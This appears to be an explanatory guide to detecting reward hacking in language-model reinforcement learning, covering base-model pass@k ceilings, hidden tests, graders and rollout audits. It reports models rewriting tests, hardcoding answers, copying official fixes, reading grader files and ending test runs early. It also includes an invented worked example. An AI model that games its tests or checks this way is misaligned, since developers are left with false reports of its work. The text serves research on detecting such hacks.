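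Some models never exploit an available flaw. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number game into a programming task with two files, one containing the numbers and the target and the other containing the test. The model can write a correct expression, but it can also change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A rollout is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Khalifa and colleagues trained the models on the proxy reward, plus a small reward for formatting, and used the true reward only to measure hacking.

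Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to hack and six became better at the game. Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not hacked and first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks. The hacking rate was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but by the end Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its attempts with greedy decoding and 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Either kind of model could have produced a high training reward, but the true reward distinguished them.

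### Hidden tests and independent graders

For a flagged programming task, developers can check the programs that earned reward against hidden tests, which the model never saw. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well hidden tests detect hacking. The researchers gave hard problems from LiveCodeBench to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI). The agents could read and edit the visible tests, but the researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. They also reviewed suspicious solutions by hand.

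On 145 problems with clear specifications, nine solutions across the three agents passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test:

| Human verdict | Passed visible tests, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 4 |
| Heuristic that does not solve the general problem | 3 |
| Reward hack | 2 |

The four honest attempts were false positives. An honest program may fail a hidden test because it misses an edge case or runs too slowly, and each of these four failed only one. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code were false negatives, passing every hidden test because the problem's tests covered too few kinds of input. Developers should look at how many hidden tests a program fails and why, and should not treat a perfect score as proof.

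Language models that read the finished code made few mistakes on these problems. GPT-4.1 made none, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest solution. With only 12 true cases, the sample is too small to rank the best judges.

Nine other problems had ambiguous or faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several valid outputs. Codex hardcoded the expected answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 clear ones. Developers should therefore check whether a correct solution to a flagged prompt can pass its tests. If no correct solution can pass, almost any reward on that prompt comes from a hack.

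An independent grader is one that was not used in training, such as a second test suite or a language model that reads the solution. It can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 answers from a training run on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. All had passed the original tests but failed MBPP+, a much larger set of generated tests.

Only 47.57% of these answers contained verified bugs, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In most other cases the evaluation was at fault: an extra test rejected correct code, an input broke the rules of the task, or the program hit a resource limit. Zhang first estimated 68.84%, but the figure fell as the rules for judging answers became more careful. When two graders disagree, someone has to examine the program to find out which is right.

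### Reading what the model did

Some hacks pass every test because the final program is correct. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models copied solutions already present in their environments. On one task, a model used a Git command to display the official fix and then edited the function to match. Other models copied the missing code from a build folder or a second source folder. Hidden tests would accept these programs, so the evidence of copying is in the model's actions. *Maco-RL* removed the leaked copies and protected the test files.

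*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes a systematic way to review rollouts from an agent that does office tasks. Automatic detectors first check for signs such as a manipulated environment or a high reward for little work. A reviewer then examines each rollout in the context of its task, and every suspicious case gets a second, independent review. For serious cases, the team also checks the raw tool calls and the grader's evidence.

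The team confirms a hack only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Ordinary mistakes do not count, and cases with missing evidence remain unknown. The audit found agents that had recovered answers from grader files or from public copies of the source dataset. It also found that the grader had rewarded plausible fabrications on tasks that needed a tool the agent didn't have.

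The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence than its actions. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems with one of two flaws: either the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. With the flawed grader, models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

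Wang, Joshi and colleagues asked a large language model to detect hacks from the reasoning alone. They scored it with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of hacks found with the share of flagged cases that were hacks. In one comparison, the score levelled off near 0.7 on math problems and stayed below 0.1 on programming problems.

Another method does not require the developer to know the flaw. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer and records the reward. A model that relies on a shortcut can often earn the reward early. In the same comparison, this method reached an F1 close to 1 on math and about 0.6 on programming. The method assumes that the exploit is easier than the task, and a model that has become very good at a problem might also reach the answer early. The shape of the reward curve is even weaker evidence, because real learning can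 also produce sudden jumps.

### Closing the suspected flaw

Once developers suspect a particular flaw, they can remove it and check whether the reward persists. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used this method to label individual answers. Where the grader was faulty, they rescored the answers with a correct grader. Where the prompt leaked the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and ran the model again. A model that solves the problem should still succeed, while one that copies the supplied answer will fail.

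The trusted grader must not depend on anything the model can change. In *Countdown-Code*, the true reward uses the original numbers and target, so editing either file doesn't affect it. For a coding agent, developers can copy the finished program into a clean environment with the original tests.

Rescoring identifies hacked outputs but does not show what the model would have learned without the flaw. To find that out, developers have to repeat the training run with the flaw fixed. If the new model also exceeds base pass@k on the flagged prompt, training can produce the exceedance without the flaw. If it does not, the flaw probably caused the exceedance, though chance differences between runs could also explain the result. A single repetition can therefore mislead. On the easier problems in the LeetCode experiment, four of ten runs never began hacking even though the flaw was present.

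### Errors the base model already made

A model can earn reward for wrong answers without having learned to cheat. If the base model often makes a particular mistake and the tests fail to catch it, training will reward that mistake. Zhang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, with five runs of 400 steps for each of two graders. One grader used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used the MBPP+ tests, about 105 per problem.

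Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the stronger tests, but there was almost no difference in the models' ability. On held-out problems, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely.

To find out where the wrong answers came from, Zhang checked, as a control, whether the base models also made 11 recurring errors found across three model families. Zhang drew new samples from each base model and kept the answers that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. For nine of the 11 errors, the wrong output was at least as common among these answers as among the trained model's.

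Other measurements were consistent with this. In the Qwen runs, the share of rewarded answers that failed the stronger tests rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. For the most common error, all 55 confirmed cases were different programs, so the model had not converged on a single exploit. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made. The experiment covers only small models and fairly short runs.

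The same control works on a flagged prompt. Developers collect the rewarded outputs that an independent grader rejects, then look for the same errors in base-model samples that passed the original grader. If the errors are about as common in those samples and have not become more frequent during training, the model was probably not learning to exploit the grader. If they were absent or very rare at first and then spread, it is more likely that the model learned to exploit the grader.

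The test overwriting in the LeetCode experiment belongs in the second category, since it rose from at most 0.09% of answers to 79%. The boundary between the categories is still blurred, because training may have started from the few hacks that the base model produced by chance. In both categories the rewarded outputs don't do the intended task, so the exceedance is not benign. The main remedy for selected errors is better tests, but a model that has learned an exploit may also use it elsewhere.

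A quick audit before training can show which problems to check. Zhang drew 16 samples per problem from the base model and measured how many of the passing answers failed the stronger tests. On the problems the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the answers rewarded during training failed those tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks. The numbers here are invented, and tasks in the same group have the same figures to keep the arithmetic simple. The logged training reward is 0.62, and the base model's average pass@16, estimated from 64 samples per task, is 0.41. The averaged check flags the run, and the per-prompt check flags 400 tasks.

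The logged reward includes a bonus of 0.05 for code that compiles, which the model earns on 80% of its attempts. Without the bonus, its success rate is 0.62 − 0.04 = 0.58. The tasks fall into six groups, although the developer does not know this yet:

| Group | Tasks | Trained success rate | Measured base pass@16 | Why the measured limit is low | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.56 | 0.62 | Not flagged | 0.62 |
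| B | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Token limit too short | 0.70 |
| C | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Grader could not find the code | 0.80 |
| D | 80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Unsuitable chat template | 0.75 |
| E | 80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | k too small | 0.81 at k = 256 |
| F | 20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | No measurement problem found | 0.00 |

The developer applies the controls in order. Giving the base model the training run's token limit raises pass@16 on the 120 tasks in group B from 0.10 to 0.70, which adds 120 × 0.60 / 1,000 = 0.072 to the average. Tolerant rescoring then corrects the base model's score on group C, and a better prompt corrects its score on group D. Neither control changes the trained model's score, because its code was already readable and it keeps its original prompt.

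| After this step | Trained success rate | Average base pass@16 | Tasks still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the bonus | 0.580 | 0.410 | 400 |
| Equalising the token limits | 0.580 | 0.482 | 280 |
| Rescoring with a tolerant grader | 0.580 | 0.552 | 180 |
| Using a better prompt | 0.580 | 0.604 | 100 |

The averaged check no longer raises an alarm, but the success rate is still above the limit on 100 tasks. The developer draws 1,024 new base-model samples on each, or 102,400 in total, and increases k to 256. In group E, a pass@16 of 0.10 corresponds to a pass@256 of 1 − 0.90^16, or about 0.81, so the success rate is no longer above the limit on any of the group's 80 tasks.

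On each of the 20 tasks in group F, all 1,024 new base-model samples fail, so the base model's pass@256 is below 53% with 95% confidence. The trained model solves each task in 51 of 64 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 68% to 88%. The intervals do not overlap, so the exceedance on these tasks is real.

Twelve of the 20 tasks ask for a single program, and eight involve repairing software over many turns. The developer repeats the training run without the single-program tasks, and the new model still exceeds the limit on nine of them. For the repair tasks, the developer starts the base model partway through successful rollouts. As the starting point moves later, the base model's success rate rises steadily on five tasks and jumps at a single step on three. These results give a plausible benign explanation for 14 of the 20 tasks, but not for the other six.

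The developer then runs hidden tests on the rewarded programs for all 20 tasks and reads the rollouts:

| | Honest | Hacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible honest explanation | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| No explanation yet | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

In the two hacked tasks in the first row, the model's program ended the test run early, and the grader counted this as a pass. This general exploit worked even on tasks that the developer had removed from training. In the other four hacked tasks, the model edited a test. Of the two honest tasks in the second row, one was a task the model could learn only with direct practice, and the other was one in which it made a single good decision.

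The developer closes both flaws and rescores the trained model's saved outputs on all 1,000 tasks. The average success rate falls from 0.58 to 0.55. The six hacked tasks account for 6 × 0.80 / 1,000 = 0.0048 of the drop. The other 42 × 0.60 / 1,000 = 0.0252 comes from 42 tasks in groups B to E, where every rewarded output was a hack. The earlier corrections were right about these 42 tasks, because the base model could solve them honestly within k attempts, even though the trained model hacked them instead.

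### False alarms and missed hacks

Every correction that raises the limit removes false alarms but also lets more hacks go unnoticed. In the example, the first list of 400 tasks contained all 48 hacked tasks and 352 honest ones, while the final list contained 6 hacked tasks and 14 honest ones. The corrections removed 96% of the false alarms and 88% of the hacked tasks.

Choosing k or the prompt more carefully cannot remove this trade-off. A model can produce a base pass@k of 0.70 and a trained success rate of 0.60 on a task whether it solved the task or cheated.

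Hacks that the base model already samples raise the limit before training begins. If the base model solves a task honestly with probability c per attempt and hacks it with probability h, the measured limit is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − c − h)^k

With c at 0.5%, h at 1% and k = 64, the limit is 62%, or 27% if only honest solutions count. A trained model that earns reward on half of its attempts, all by hacking, exceeds the 27% limit but not the 62% limit.

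Developers can estimate c and h separately by labelling the base model's samples. In a LeetCode setting with the same kind of flaw, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem before training and sorted them into hacks, correct solutions and everything else. Labelling requires a grader that can recognise the hack. Developers who have one can also apply it to the trained model's outputs, which makes the ceiling check unnecessary for that flaw.

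### When to use the check

The ceiling check is most useful when the developer already has base-model samples, for instance from filtering the training prompts by difficulty, and has no easy way to verify the rewarded outputs. It works best on short tasks with answers that are hard to guess. The developer can then start by reading the outputs for the flagged prompts. In the worked example, 30% of the tasks on the final list were hacked, compared with about 5% of all tasks.

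The check is of little use if base pass@k is close to 1 on most prompts, because almost no success rate can exceed it. It is equally unhelpful on long tool-use tasks that the base model almost never completes, because nearly every success is flagged.

Developers should use direct evidence instead of comparing training reward with the base model's pass@k in two situations. If a trusted grader takes little compute to run, as in *Countdown-Code*, they can score every saved rollout with it. If they already know of a flaw, the comparison adds little, so they should fix the flaw and rescore the outputs.

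Developers who have no trusted grader and know of no flaw can read a random sample of rewarded outputs as well as the flagged ones. In the example, hacks made up about 4.5% of the rewarded outputs outside the final list, so a random sample of 100 would have had a 99% chance of containing at least one. This check would not have required any base-model samples. If hacks made up only 0.1% of the rewarded outputs, the chance would be about 10%, and a list of suspicious prompts would be much more useful.
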